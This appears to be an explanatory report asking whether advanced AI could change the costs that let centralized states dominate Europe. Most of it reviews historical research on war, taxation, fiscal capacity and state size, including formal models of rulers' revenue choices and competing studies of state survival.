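# Could advanced AI change the cost structure that made centralized states dominant?

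## What does it mean to say that centralized states had a cost advantage?

A centralized state taxes and enforces rules over a whole territory from one center, without relying on self-governing local lords or contractors. Between about 1500 and 1900, such states displaced most rival forms of rule in Europe, including city-states, leagues of trading towns, territories under bishops and loosely joined empires. Historians and economists still argue about why. A leading explanation is that war became expensive, rulers who could tax on a large scale could pay for it, and many of the others lost their land or their independence. If that explanation is right, the centralized state's dominance depends on costs that can change.

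Advanced artificial intelligence may change these costs. As of late 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether such systems favor governments or the people who would resist them depends on which costs AI lowers and for whom.

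### Europe in 1500 and in 1800

In much of Europe in 1500, a lord, a bishop, a town and a distant emperor might all claim some authority over the same village. An early version of Voth and Gennaioli's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* describes hundreds of statelets and principalities with weak central authority and overlapping jurisdictions. Europe was already fragmented around 990, and the sociologist Charles Tilly observed that it was most fragmented where there were the most cities, in a passage reproduced in Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018). The fragmentation was still there in the 1690s, when a merchant on the Rhine met a toll booth every six miles and paid duties to different states, according to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* (2023).

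Rulers fought largely with other people's soldiers. A king called on armed lords to bring their followers, and these lords were also his most likely rivals at home. Cities with cash could hire professionals. Abramson notes in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) that a city could hire an Italian mercenary captain and his men for a campaign season at a negotiated price.

By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had permanent professional armies far stronger than any other armed group in their territory. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth 2015) puts the combined yearly revenue of the major European powers at 214 tons of silver in 1500 and 4,400 tons around 1780. Part of the increase came from population growth, and much of the rest came from heavier taxation. Austria's army grew from 9,000 men in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780. The military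 revolution was behind these increases in revenue and army size. Between about 1450 and 1700, changes in guns, fortresses, drill and the size of armies made European war far more expensive.

Estimates of how many states disappeared vary. Boix (2010), in *State-Building in Historical Perspective*, counts about 200 states, principalities and city-states in 1450 and about 25 states in 1830. Tilly's older count, which Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011) repeats, falls from some 500 independent units in 1500 to twenty-odd four centuries later. Consolidation was still incomplete in 1800. The belt of land from the Low Countries to central Italy stayed fragmented at least until the Napoleonic wars, and Abramson finds that the typical European state in 1790 was still small. A few very large, well-funded states had emerged but had not yet replaced all the small ones.

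### What counts as a state

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a political community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a given territory. Hardly any government strictly meets this definition, because there are always smugglers, feuding families and private guards. Legitimacy is also hard to observe five centuries later. Abramson therefore drops legitimacy and requires only a "quasi-monopoly", a clear preponderance of force within the territory. This report uses "monopoly on coercion" in that sense, which is always a matter of degree.

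To apply the looser test to old maps, Abramson uses three working criteria:

- No foreign power occupies the territory. When Castile and Aragon drove the Moors from Granada, the emirate ceased to be a state and its land became part of Castile.
- The unit has the capacity to tax. Worms enters the data as a state in 1184 and Lübeck in 1226, when each gained the right to collect taxes and tolls within its boundaries.
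- Territories with a common executive count as one state. The scattered lands of the Wittelsbach family are a single state while one man heads them, and several once the family divides them among its branches.

Under these rules, the Holy Roman Empire (a loose union covering most of the German lands) and the Hanseatic League (an alliance of northern trading towns) are both collections of states. The Hanseatic League could field armies, but when it fought the Danish crown in 1360 it could not compel all its members to take part, and its harshest penalty for a city that refused to pay was expulsion. The Swabian League, a similar alliance of southern German towns, needed forty-odd city commissioners to approve its battlefield maneuvers, which is partly why it lost to a smaller force at Döffingen in 1388.

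A state can meet all three criteria and still not be centralized, because the criteria establish who has final authority in a place but not how far that authority extends into local government. Lübeck meets them, and so does a monarchy whose provinces each keep their own parliament and officials, provided they answer to one ruler.

### Size, force and revenue

Writers on the rise of the state often fail to distinguish three outcomes: how much territory a state covers, how fully it monopolizes force inside its borders, and how large a share of its people's income it can collect as revenue (its fiscal capacity).

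A state could be large and still collect little revenue centrally. The Ottoman Empire stretched from the Balkans to Egypt, and by size alone it was among the most successful states of its age. Yet its central treasury probably received less than 4 percent of the economy's total output in cash throughout the early modern period, according to *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2010). In the eighteenth century, its leading provincial families kept their own armed followers, who collected taxes locally and sometimes fought the sultan's government. Venice, by contrast, was a city with modest territory, but its revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 percent greater than that of France, on the figures Abramson cites.

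Karaman and Pamuk estimate that central taxes in most European countries rose from under 5 percent of national income in the sixteenth century to between 5 and 10 percent by the 1780s, with Britain and the Netherlands above 10. They warn that the income figures behind these ratios are rough. They find that a significant part of the rise came from centralization, as money that local middlemen had once kept or spent began to reach the treasury. A state could therefore grow much stronger without its subjects paying correspondingly more.

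AI could move the three outcomes in different directions. Cheap automated surveillance might strengthen a government's control over the use of force without changing its borders, while at the same time automation might reduce the wages it taxes. A prediction that AI will "strengthen the state" is hard to assess unless the forecaster specifies which outcome they mean.

### The costs of ruling

Some costs of rule are fixed, meaning they are much the same whether the ruler has ten thousand subjects or ten million. The economic historian Richard Bean based his theory of the large state on these costs. He argued that powerful siege guns raised the fixed costs of defense beyond what small local rulers could afford, whereas a large state could spread them over many taxpayers. Size also adds costs, since orders, supplies and reports have to travel farther. Bean allowed for this but argued that artillery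 shifted the balance in favor of large states. Tilly thought the timing was wrong, because new fortifications soon countered the guns, but he accepted that the expense of those fortifications helped states with a larger tax base.

Collecting taxes also costs money. In eighteenth-century England, about 90 percent of gross tax revenue reached the central treasury. Karaman and Pamuk report an estimate of only 40 percent for France before the Revolution. At those rates, the same gross revenue gave the English treasury more than twice as much to spend. The Ottoman treasury received about a third of what remained after collection expenses, and tax farmers (investors who bought the right to collect a tax), financiers and high officials divided the rest.

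Relying on those middlemen creates the cost of rule that is hardest to measure. A ruler acts through agents, who want pay and may steal, desert or change sides. Before the French Revolution, no European monarch could afford enough professional staff to govern ordinary subjects directly. Monarchs therefore governed through local magnates, who took their pay from the districts they ran. This made them cheap for the monarch but also gave them the means to rebel. Force alone does not solve the problem. Harrison (2013), in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*, gives the example of Stalin's labor camps, where the authorities had nearly total control over the prisoners but still had to devise ever more elaborate rewards to get them to work. AI may affect this cost more directly than any other cost of rule, because software that does clerical or police work replaces people who could refuse to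 do it.

Gennaioli and Voth give the cost of pushing the magnates aside a simple mathematical form. Their ruler takes over tax collection district by district, crushing or buying off each local power holder, and begins where resistance is weakest. Every further district is therefore harder than the last. With resistance spread evenly between mild and fierce, the cost of raising revenue R comes to

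C(R) = c · R²

so that doubling revenue costs four times as much. The number c is larger in countries with strong regional lords or deep ethnic and religious divisions. In this model the advantage goes to rulers who happen to face little resistance at home. A divided country cannot acquire it simply by deciding to centralize.

### Protection as a business

To explain why people bear such costs, Tilly compared governments to protection rackets in a 1985 essay. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. Governments also sell protection, and they fit this definition when they have invented or provoked the dangers they protect against, or are themselves the greatest danger to their subjects.

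The arithmetic comes from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, and can extract 75 million in taxes. He keeps 25 million, which Lane called tribute. A rival who needed 70 million to control the same land would keep only 5 million, leaving him 20 million less to spend on the next war. That difference is the first prince's cost advantage. Tilly uses this arithmetic but objects to Lane's treating taxpayers as customers, since their only alternative to paying was to suffer the consequences.

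In Tilly's account, the protection racket became regular government largely by accident. Lords fought to check or overcome their competitors, and they needed money, men and food to do it. To extract these regularly, they needed collectors, accountants and courts, and extraction was easier once they had disarmed the other armed men in their territory. The Tudors broke up the great nobles' armed bands and razed their fortresses in England, and Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in France in the 1620s. Where ordinary people resisted hard enough, they won concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal.

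Boix describes a related family of economic models in which a "roving bandit", who loots and moves on, becomes a "stationary bandit", who stays and takes a regular share. The bandit settles down if he is patient enough to prefer a steady income to a single haul. Boix adds that there have been few empirical tests of these models. Tilly also acknowledged that his own essay brought "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name." The essay proposes a mechanism, and historical evidence is needed to establish how often it operated.

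### Entry price and money sensitivity

Lane's prince had one rival to worry about. A cheaper weapon or tool could give him many more, but it would not necessarily weaken the center, because entry price and money sensitivity are different quantities. The entry price is the least an actor must spend to have a usable version of a capability. Money sensitivity is how strongly extra revenue raises the chance of winning a conflict.

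Gennaioli and Voth write the second quantity as λ. In their model a ruler's military strength depends on the size of his army and on his revenue R raised to the power λ, and his chance of victory is his share of the two sides' combined strength. If the armies are of equal size they cancel out, and the chance that ruler H beats ruler F is

p = R_H^λ / (R_H^λ + R_F^λ)

Suppose the price of a new weapon falls to $100,000, which a rebel band can afford, and the government spends $10 million, a hundred times as much.

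| Money sensitivity (λ) | Government's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 99% |

The entry price is the same in every row. At λ = 0, the government's extra millions give it no advantage, so the cheap weapon makes the rebels its equals. At λ = 1, the rebels can still fight but will almost certainly lose. A cheap weapon therefore weakens the central government only if the government gains little by spending a hundred times more than the rebels.

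A low entry price also lets in more challengers, which makes the government more likely to lose to at least one of them. If it fights ten separate bands, outspends each a hundredfold, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 94 percent chance of losing at least one fight when λ is 0.25, and under 10 percent when λ is 1. The formula does not include an entry price, since any positive sum buys some chance of victory. It also counts only wins and losses, although a band that cannot win may still make a district too expensive to govern.

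Hardware alone also doesn't determine how much money matters. Small armies routed much larger ones at Marathon, Cannae and Agincourt, which Harrison attributes to the larger force collapsing into a leaderless crowd. He argues that scale and resources became decisive in the two world wars only because both sides had armies that could hold together after terrible defeats. AI raises the same two questions. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so entry costs little more than a suitable computer. How much better a government would do with a hundred times the computing power depends on λ, which can't be inferred from the price of the download.

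## How did costlier war favor rulers who could tax?

Medieval rulers fought one another constantly, yet few built strong central governments. England and France fought on and off for more than a century in the Hundred Years War, and the Italian cities fought many wars among themselves. Frequent war therefore cannot explain on its own why European states' revenue rose sharply after 1500. War became somewhat rarer as states grew stronger. Great powers were at war in about 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700, but in only 78 percent of the years of the eighteenth century, when armies and taxes were far larger. The leading explanation is that revenue rose because war became more expensive.

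### Cannon, fortresses, drill and fleets

Cannon spread in Europe after 1400. Castles that had once held out for a year could now fall within hours, according to Gennaioli and Voth. Italian engineers responded with a new kind of fortress, the *trace italienne*. Its thick, brick-faced earthen ramparts could absorb cannon fire, and defenders on its angled bastions could shoot along every stretch of wall. The design worked well but was so expensive that Louis XIV, on hearing the bill for the fortress at Besançon, supposedly asked whether it was made of gold.

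These fortresses also made wars longer. An army that won in the field still had to capture the enemy's fortresses one by one, and its ruler had to feed and pay the besiegers for as long as that took. The soldier and statesman Roger Boyle wrote in the 1670s that there were now twenty sieges for every battle.

Infantry became more expensive as well. Soldiers needed practice to use firearms in formation, and from the time of the Dutch revolt against Spain, armies began to keep their men in garrison and drill them continuously. Rulers who had once hired troops for a summer now paid them in peacetime too. Navies changed in the same way. In 1588, England beat the Spanish Armada with converted merchant ships. After 1650, the naval powers kept large numbers of warships ready for the next conflict, along with the dockyards and food stores to support them. Even a smaller ship in the eighteenth-century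 English navy cost more than the total capital of the largest industrial companies.

The sixteenth-century Spanish soldier and diplomat Bernardino de Mendoza expected victory to go to "whoever possesses the last escudo." Governments regularly devoted 80 percent or more of their spending to the military, and in wartime military costs alone often exceeded tax revenue, so rulers borrowed the rest.

Some rulers raised the money for costlier wars and others didn't. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as yearly revenue per head divided by the daily wage of an urban worker. Between 1500 and around 1780, it rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5 in England but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5 percent of it in 1780. By the end of the eighteenth century, Poland's neighbors had divided the whole country among themselves.

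### Bean's fixed costs and Tilly's loop

Bean's *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) argues that large states could spread the fixed costs of war over more taxpayers. If, for example, a fortress that can withstand cannon costs 100,000 coins a year, each household must pay ten coins in a principality of 10,000 households, but only a tenth of a coin in a kingdom of a million. On this argument, small polities could not survive, however well their rulers governed. Bean dates the rise of large states to between 1400 and 1600, and he cites an estimate that the Spanish royal treasury's revenue rose from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504.

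Besides disputing Bean's dating of the siege gun, Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that naval warfare was becoming more decisive over the same period, which could have favored small maritime powers such as the Dutch Republic. He added that Poland and Russia remained large but loosely knit, so the trend toward bigger states was less clear than Bean supposed. Tilly also thought Bean had understated the importance of capital. Rich banking families backed every successful dynasty, and a small state with good access to lenders could afford walls and ships that a large, poor one could not. If so, fixed costs hurt states that were short of money, which were not always the small ones. The distinction between size and access to money matters because Abramson disputes that war selected for size at all.

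In Tilly's own account, war and taxation reinforced each other. Lords taxed and disarmed the people in their territories so that they could fight. The tax collectors, courts and police they set up to do this outlasted the war, as did the bureaucracy that supplied the standing army. These institutions made it easier to extract more revenue, which paid for another war.

The loop seldom ran backward, because taxes that rose in wartime rarely fell all the way back afterward. Britain's government took 15 percent of the country's income in taxes at the start of its wars with Napoleon and 24 percent by the end. Debt was part of the reason taxes stayed high, since rulers still owed interest on it in peacetime. King Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, at 12.5 percent interest, to pay for a war in Italy. By 1595 the French national debt had reached 300 million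 francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue.

A large administration was not necessarily a sign of strength. Tilly points out that Prussia, which tried to match the armies of much larger neighbors, built an immense bureaucracy to collect enough tax from a small population. Holland raised high taxes with a small bureaucracy because it was rich and its people did most of their business through markets, where wealth was easier to tax.

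Tilly's loop explains why a state that keeps fighting wars tends to grow. It explains Poland less well, since Poland faced the same dangers as its neighbors but did not raise the revenue to meet them.

### A model of two rulers

Gennaioli and Voth treat state-building as an investment that the danger of war can make either more or less attractive. Their model has two rulers, H and F, each in a country where local power holders collect the taxes and keep them. At the start, each ruler decides how much revenue R to bring under his own control. Doing so costs him c·R², with c again standing for the strength of local resistance. He then collects R twice, once in each of two periods. In a world without war he would choose R to maximize

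2R − c·R²

and the best choice is R = 1/c.

Now suppose war breaks out in the first period with probability θ. If it does, both rulers spend all of that period's revenue on fighting. In the second period, the winner collects the revenue of both countries and the loser gets nothing. Most real defeats were less harsh, but conquest did bring in revenue. Frederick the Great of Prussia covered between a third and a half of the cost of the Seven Years War with money from territories he occupied. Prussia also more than doubled Silesia's taxes after taking it from Austria, by replacing tax farmers with salaried officials and suppressing the province's assembly.

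With armies of equal size, ruler H's chance of winning, p, again depends only on the two revenues and on λ, the money sensitivity of war. His expected payoff is

(1 − θ)·2R_H + θ·p·(R_H + R_F) − c·R_H²

and F's payoff has the same form. If c is the same in both countries, both rulers settle on the same revenue, which satisfies

c·R = 1 + (θ/2)·[λ/2 − 1/2 − 1]

The bracket contains everything that war does to a ruler's incentives. Extra revenue improves his odds of seizing his rival's income, which adds λ/2. He has an even chance of losing whatever he has built, which subtracts 1/2. He also has to burn his first period's revenue on the fighting, which subtracts 1. Rearranged, the result is

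R = (1/c)·[1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

When λ = 1, a 50 percent risk of war (θ = 0.5) lowers revenue by a quarter, from 1/c in peace to 0.75/c. When λ = 5, the same risk raises revenue by a quarter, to 1.25/c. Revenue is unchanged at λ = 3.

Gennaioli and Voth prove that this is the only equilibrium when λ is 1 or less. When λ is above 1, there may be several equilibria or none, and the formula holds only if a symmetric equilibrium exists. One does exist in the example with λ = 5, because if one ruler raises 1.25/c, the other cannot do better than to raise the same amount.

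### Who attacks and who gives up

At low values of λ, a ruler who raises more revenue becomes a more tempting target without becoming much safer. The richest king in the region still loses a large share of his wars. Poorer rulers have little to lose and much to gain, so they are the ones who attack.

A small example shows how this reverses as λ rises. Suppose one ruler has revenue of 3 and the other has 1. Each can keep what he has or start a war, which destroys a tenth of their combined revenue and gives the winner the remaining 3.6. A ruler attacks if he expects more from war than from peace.

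| λ | Richer ruler expects from war (3 in peace) | Poorer ruler expects from war (1 in peace) | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | The poorer ruler |
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.90 | Neither |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.36 | The richer ruler |

The example takes the two revenues as given. Gennaioli and Voth use a simpler formula for the odds of winning and find the same pattern when rulers choose their revenues with the risk of war in mind. War is most likely when money matters either very little or a great deal to the outcome. It moves revenue and land from larger states to smaller ones when money matters little, which keeps the continent fragmented, and concentrates them when money matters a great deal.

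In the simpler formula, p = ½ + λ(R_H − R_F), the odds change in a straight line with the difference in revenue, so λ is on a different scale here. Gennaioli and Voth use it to compare a cohesive country, where c is low, with a divided one, where c is high. The danger of war pushes a ruler's revenue above its peacetime level only if λ is greater than three-quarters of his c, so as λ rises, this happens first in the cohesive country. If c is 1 in the cohesive country and 1.2 in the divided one, and θ is again 0.5, the revenues are as follows.

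| λ (straight-line version) | Cohesive country (1.00 in peace) | Divided country (0.83 in peace) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

At λ = 0.8, the danger of war makes the cohesive state stronger than it would have been in peace and the divided state weaker, though the divided ruler's revenue still increases slowly as λ rises. He cuts back outright only if his spending also buys less on the battlefield than his rival's. The cohesive ruler then invests heavily to take his neighbor's revenue, and the neighbor invests less because he is unlikely to keep what he builds. Poland looks like such a case. Reform there failed because decisions in the assembly of nobles had to be unanimous.

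A ruler can lower resistance to central taxation by sharing the proceeds. A local lord has no reason to fight it if his share is at least as large as what he used to collect himself, but he has to believe the ruler will keep paying. Gennaioli and Voth treat assemblies and legal limits on the crown as a costly way to make that promise believable. In their model, a ruler under threat has more reason to bear the cost if his realm is cohesive than if it is divided.

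War could also destroy limits on rulers' power. Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, use planned troop movements from secret military communications to estimate how exposure to the Thirty Years' War changed German towns. In their account, rulers gained executive power during the war, when someone had to prevent plunder and coordinate supplies. Afterward, rulers used that power to consolidate autocratic rule through propaganda and repression. The same war could thus strengthen a state's ability to tax and weaken its parliament.

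The model also leaves out most of a ruler's possible opponents at home. Its local power holders cannot band together or side with an invader, and their resistance costs the ruler the same in war as in peace. The model has no rebels who could take over the government, so it cannot show cheaper firearms arming an uprising. It also has no firms with power of their own. In this model, λ measures how much money helps one ruler against another, which may be quite different from how much it helps a ruler against a rebellion.

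### The battle record

Gennaioli and Voth tested whether money came to matter more by recording the results of 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800, 80 of them at sea. Before 1650, the richer power won less than half the time, and a bigger lead in revenue did not help. Some battles were draws, so the poorer power did not necessarily win most battles. After 1650, richer powers won clearly more often, and the further ahead they were in revenue, the better they did.

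The regressions cover at most 257 of these battles because they also require revenue and population figures for both sides. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the richer side's revenue lead raised its chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. Having a larger population made no systematic difference, which fits an age when rulers with cash could hire soldiers from almost anywhere.

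The evidence that money came to matter more for winning battles is weaker. Gennaioli and Voth estimate its effect with a probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The coefficient on revenue is 0.45 before 1650, from 38 battles, and 0.62 afterward, from 215. The later figure is significant only at the 10 percent level, although Gennaioli and Voth call it "highly significant". The earlier one is so imprecise that the gap between the two could easily be chance. Among battles without allies, the coefficient instead falls from 1.49 before 1650 to 0.66 after, but the earlier figure rests on only 22 battles and means very little. The case for a change around 1650 depends mainly on the simple win rates.

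On the scale of the model's original win formula, a probit coefficient of 0.62 corresponds to a λ of roughly 1 for battles, well below the 3 needed for the danger of war to strengthen two evenly matched states. But a war consists of many battles, and a modest advantage in each can add up to a large one, so λ was probably higher for wars.

The data exclude sieges, civil conflicts and peasant revolts. If Boyle was even roughly right about his twenty sieges, the data omit most of the expensive fighting, and money probably mattered most in sieges. Because revolts are also missing, even a precise estimate from these battles would describe only contests between governments, not how much a government gains by outspending its own rebellious subjects.

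### Did revenue follow?

The model's more distinctive prediction is that divided states fell behind as money became more important. Gennaioli and Voth test this on 17 European states between 1500 and 1780. They count a state as divided if it scores high on a combined measure of land area, ethnic diversity and the number of independent states that existed on its territory in 1300. Before 1650, tax pressure never fell from one fifty-year period to the next in cohesive states, while in divided states it fell 12.5 percent of the time. After 1650, it fell 12.5 percent of the time in cohesive states and 33 percent of the time in divided ones.

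Wars in neighboring countries provide a better test, since a ruler has less control over those wars than over his own. Before 1650, both cohesive and divided states raised revenue more slowly than average when their neighbors were fighting a lot. After 1650, only the divided states did. Under Tilly's loop, danger should promote taxation in both periods, so the early result favors the model. The samples are small, though. The main regressions use 53 observations, each covering one state in one period, and only 19 of them come from divided states.

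Gennaioli and Voth say they aim to see whether the basic correlations fit the theory, and they don't claim to prove cause. Trade and markets were also growing, which made more income taxable, and a state might have chosen to fight because it was already strong.

The causal evidence is stronger for one part of the argument, that the ability to tax helped states survive. In *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*, Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2024) study the territories and cities of the Holy Roman Empire. Those that reformed their finances early were more likely to survive, grew larger and pulled their scattered lands into more compact shapes. To test whether the reforms caused these outcomes, they use taxes imposed by the Empire, whose timing was close to random. Reformers raised more revenue and invested more in their armies, as the military explanation requires. They also made better dynastic marriages,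 which were a common way for ruling families to acquire land, so part of the advantage of being able to tax may not have come through war.

Costlier war also pushed revenue up long before most states had a single tax system. Dincecco and Katz (2012), in *State Capacity and Long-Run Performance*, identify when each of eleven European governments first taxed its whole country at uniform rates. They trace England's exceptionally early system to the Norman Conquest of 1066. France created one only during the Revolution, Spain in the 1840s and Denmark in 1903. Even Prussia, the usual example of a state built by war, adopted uniform taxation only after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. French conquest brought the reform to the Low Countries and Piedmont.

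## Did war really select large states?

The ability to tax helped European states survive, but that doesn't mean size did. Bellicist theory, the view that war and preparation for war produced the modern state, often comes with the further claim that costlier war eliminated small states while large ones survived. Two studies of this claim reach opposite conclusions using largely the same maps.

### The typical state shrank

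In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson traces the borders of European states from 1100 to 1790. The average area of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometers, much as the theory predicts. But a few very large states account for the increase. For nearly the whole period, at least three-quarters of Europe's states were smaller than the average.

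Abramson therefore averages the logarithms of the areas, so that a few very large states don't dominate the result. By that measure, the typical state shrank from about 8,400 square kilometers in 1100 to about 550 in 1790. The median fell from about 15,100 square kilometers to about 290.

Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already existed for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson finds no significant change in this pattern in any period, although it should have weakened or reversed during the military revolution if expensive guns and fortresses had put small states at a disadvantage.

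His explanation is that a rich city could hire enough soldiers to match a populous kingdom. Genoa raised an army of 40,000 in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War numbered an estimated 14,000. In the fourteenth century, the Della Scala lords of northern Italy had twice England's tax income. These cases count against Bean's claim that war favored size, but they count much less against Gennaioli and Voth's model, which is about revenue.

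### Towns and temperature

The decline in size varied by region. In the belt of cities between the Low Countries and Italy, states kept multiplying and shrinking. In the rest of Europe, the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and their typical size began to rise in the early sixteenth.

Abramson attributes the difference to trade. Where commerce revived from the later tenth century onward, merchants became rich enough to hire soldiers and force concessions from princes, so their towns could become independent. Kings met less resistance in areas with few towns.

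A correlation between towns and small states can't establish that towns produced small states, because independence may also have helped towns grow. Abramson needs something that changed the size of towns without directly changing politics, and he uses the climate. Cereals such as wheat grow best at a certain temperature. As the climate changed over the centuries, some districts moved closer to that temperature and could feed more townspeople, while others moved away from it. Abramson divides Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and uses temperature to predict each square's urban population. He then uses the predicted part of urban growth to estimate its effect on the number of states in the square. He finds that doubling the urban population added between just under 0.4 and just over 0.8 of a state, depending on what else he controls for.

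This technique, called an instrumental variable, works only if temperature affected the number of states through towns alone. Abramson argues that it did, because grain rarely traveled far and a local surplus would show up as more people in local towns. He also calculates that his result would hold even if temperature had a direct effect about a third as large as the estimated effect of towns. Still, better harvests could also have enriched country lords, who ran many of the smallest states. Even if the assumption holds, the estimates explain only why small states formed where they did and don't test whether war enlarged the others.

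### Matching wars to borders

That test requires connecting particular wars to particular border changes. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) does this for 1490 to 1790, matching Abramson's border data to 346 wars between states, each of which killed at least 32 people.

On Abramson's own maps, the number of states fell only from 263 to 215 over those three centuries. Territorial concentration, the probability that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state, rose from 0.09 to 0.23. To calculate it, Cederman and colleagues take each state's share of the total area, s, square it, and add up the squares:

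concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring gives large states most of the weight. A state with half the territory contributes 0.25, while fifty states with 1 percent each together contribute 0.005.

An invented map of 100 units of land shows how the typical state can shrink while land becomes more concentrated. Ten states start with equal shares. One conquers six units from each of the other nine, and later takes over all the remaining land of three of them.

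| | Number of states | Mean size | Median size | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states of 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| One state of 64, nine of 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.42 |
| One state of 76, six of 4 | 7 | 14.3 | 4 | 0.59 |

By the last row, the map has fewer states, a higher mean size, a lower median size and much higher concentration, the same four changes that the two studies report for Europe. The first round of conquest transferred more than half the land but destroyed no states, so an analysis of survival would not have detected it.

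The two studies thus largely measure different things. Abramson's log scale describes the typical state, counting a tiny abbey as much as France, while the concentration index describes the state that governed a typical piece of land. The index is the better guide to whether centralized states became dominant, because dominance depends on how much territory and how many people a state controls. But Abramson's result rules out the cruder version of the theory, in which small states could not survive the age of cannon.

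Both measures depend on what counts as a state. Abramson counts the Holy Roman Empire's territories separately, which lowers the typical state size he finds. Cederman and colleagues repeat their main analysis with a historical atlas that draws borders by actual control, and the results remain mostly consistent with the bellicist theory.

### How the great powers grew

Higher concentration could still have come from marriages and purchases rather than war. To test this, Cederman and colleagues classify each great power's territorial gains after 1490 as war-related or peaceful. They count a gain as war-related only if the power took the land from an enemy during or just after a war between the two. Land that a weak state gave up under threat counts as peaceful, so the method probably understates the role of force.

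Prussia fits the bellicist theory best. Its ruling family added a few holdings by marriage and briefly lost control of its core lands during the Thirty Years' War, but from the mid-seventeenth century on, Prussia grew mainly by conquest, in Pomerania, East Prussia and Silesia. France was already large in 1490. It grew modestly after that, gaining somewhat more land peacefully than through war. The Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire by marriage, but their later gains in the southeast came from wars against the Ottomans, with whom they never intermarried. After the mid-sixteenth century, Russia made most of its gains from other states through war.

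These four states were all winners, so their histories can't show what war did to states in general. Cederman and colleagues therefore analyze every state in five-year steps. Larger states gained more land than smaller ones, and the difference was much greater in wartime. States that had conquered a lot also tended to conquer more in later wars, which is what we would expect if each conquest helps pay for the next.

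That last result is fragile because it comes partly from comparing states like Russia with states that differed from it in many lasting ways. When Cederman and colleagues add country fixed effects, which compare each state only with its own record at other times, the estimate becomes too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence on losses is weaker still. Larger states lost more land in wartime than small ones, partly because only a large state has much to lose, whereas the theory predicts that small states lose the most. Past defeats also did not clearly predict further losses.

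Their analysis of state deaths helps explain Abramson's survival result. Large states were more likely to disappear overall and in peacetime, but in wartime, deaths were far more common among small states. Many states vanished for reasons unrelated to war, such as a union between two ruling families. Abramson's figures combine both kinds of death, so small states could outlive large ones in the data even if war was deadlier for small states.

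The strongest evidence comes from pairs of states. Cederman and colleagues record how much land one state took from the other for every possible pair in every five-year period, which gives more than three million observations. Larger states took land from smaller ones much faster when the two were at war. Past conquests again predicted further conquests, and this time most of the effect remained when the researchers compared each pair only with itself in other periods. Past wartime losses also predicted further losses. Adding measures of urban population did not change the main findings, so the towns Abramson emphasizes and the wars Tilly emphasizes could both have shaped state borders.

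The three million observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from a few hundred states over sixty periods. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Large states were more likely to start wars and usually gained when they did, so size led to war as well as resulting from it. Cederman and colleagues accept this, since in the theory war and size each lead to the other, and they doubt that any statistical technique could isolate the cause of the whole process.

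### Churches, marriages and city walls

Some scholars think war played a smaller role. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse traces the modern state to medieval institutions, especially the Catholic Church, and argues that war sometimes disrupted states' expansion. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma, as summarized by Cederman and colleagues, argue that monarchs cared more about extending the family line than about enlarging a territory, and that states grew once families left their lands to the eldest son instead of dividing them among several sons.

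The German county of Nassau illustrates how much inheritance mattered. In Abramson's maps, it is a single state until 1255, when two brothers split their inheritance. Inheritance split the northern half again in 1303, into three. One of the three, Siegen, then reunited the northern half by conquering the other two, in 1328 and 1394.

Marriage and war are also hard to separate. Many royal marriages were terms of a peace treaty, so a "peaceful" inheritance could result from an earlier war. Gorski and Sharma count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610, and conquest could explain part of that decline.

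Another argument also gives guns a role but explains their effect differently. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, start from the cost of walls that could withstand cannon. Siena began building such walls in 1553 against a threat from Florence. It finished in time but had spent so much that it couldn't pay enough mercenaries to defend them, and it soon surrendered.

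Cities could in principle have shared the cost of fortification. Fortified towns along a border protect the towns behind them, so a league could have fortified its border for less than it would cost every member to fortify itself. But the inland towns had an incentive to let the border towns pay, and rich towns preferred to spend on their own walls. The Hanseatic League gave back territory it had won from Denmark because no member would pay to hold it. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its rival The Hague from building walls, and when Spain threatened, Delft proposed burning the unfortified town down. On this account, a centralized state had an advantage because it could make the inland towns pay.

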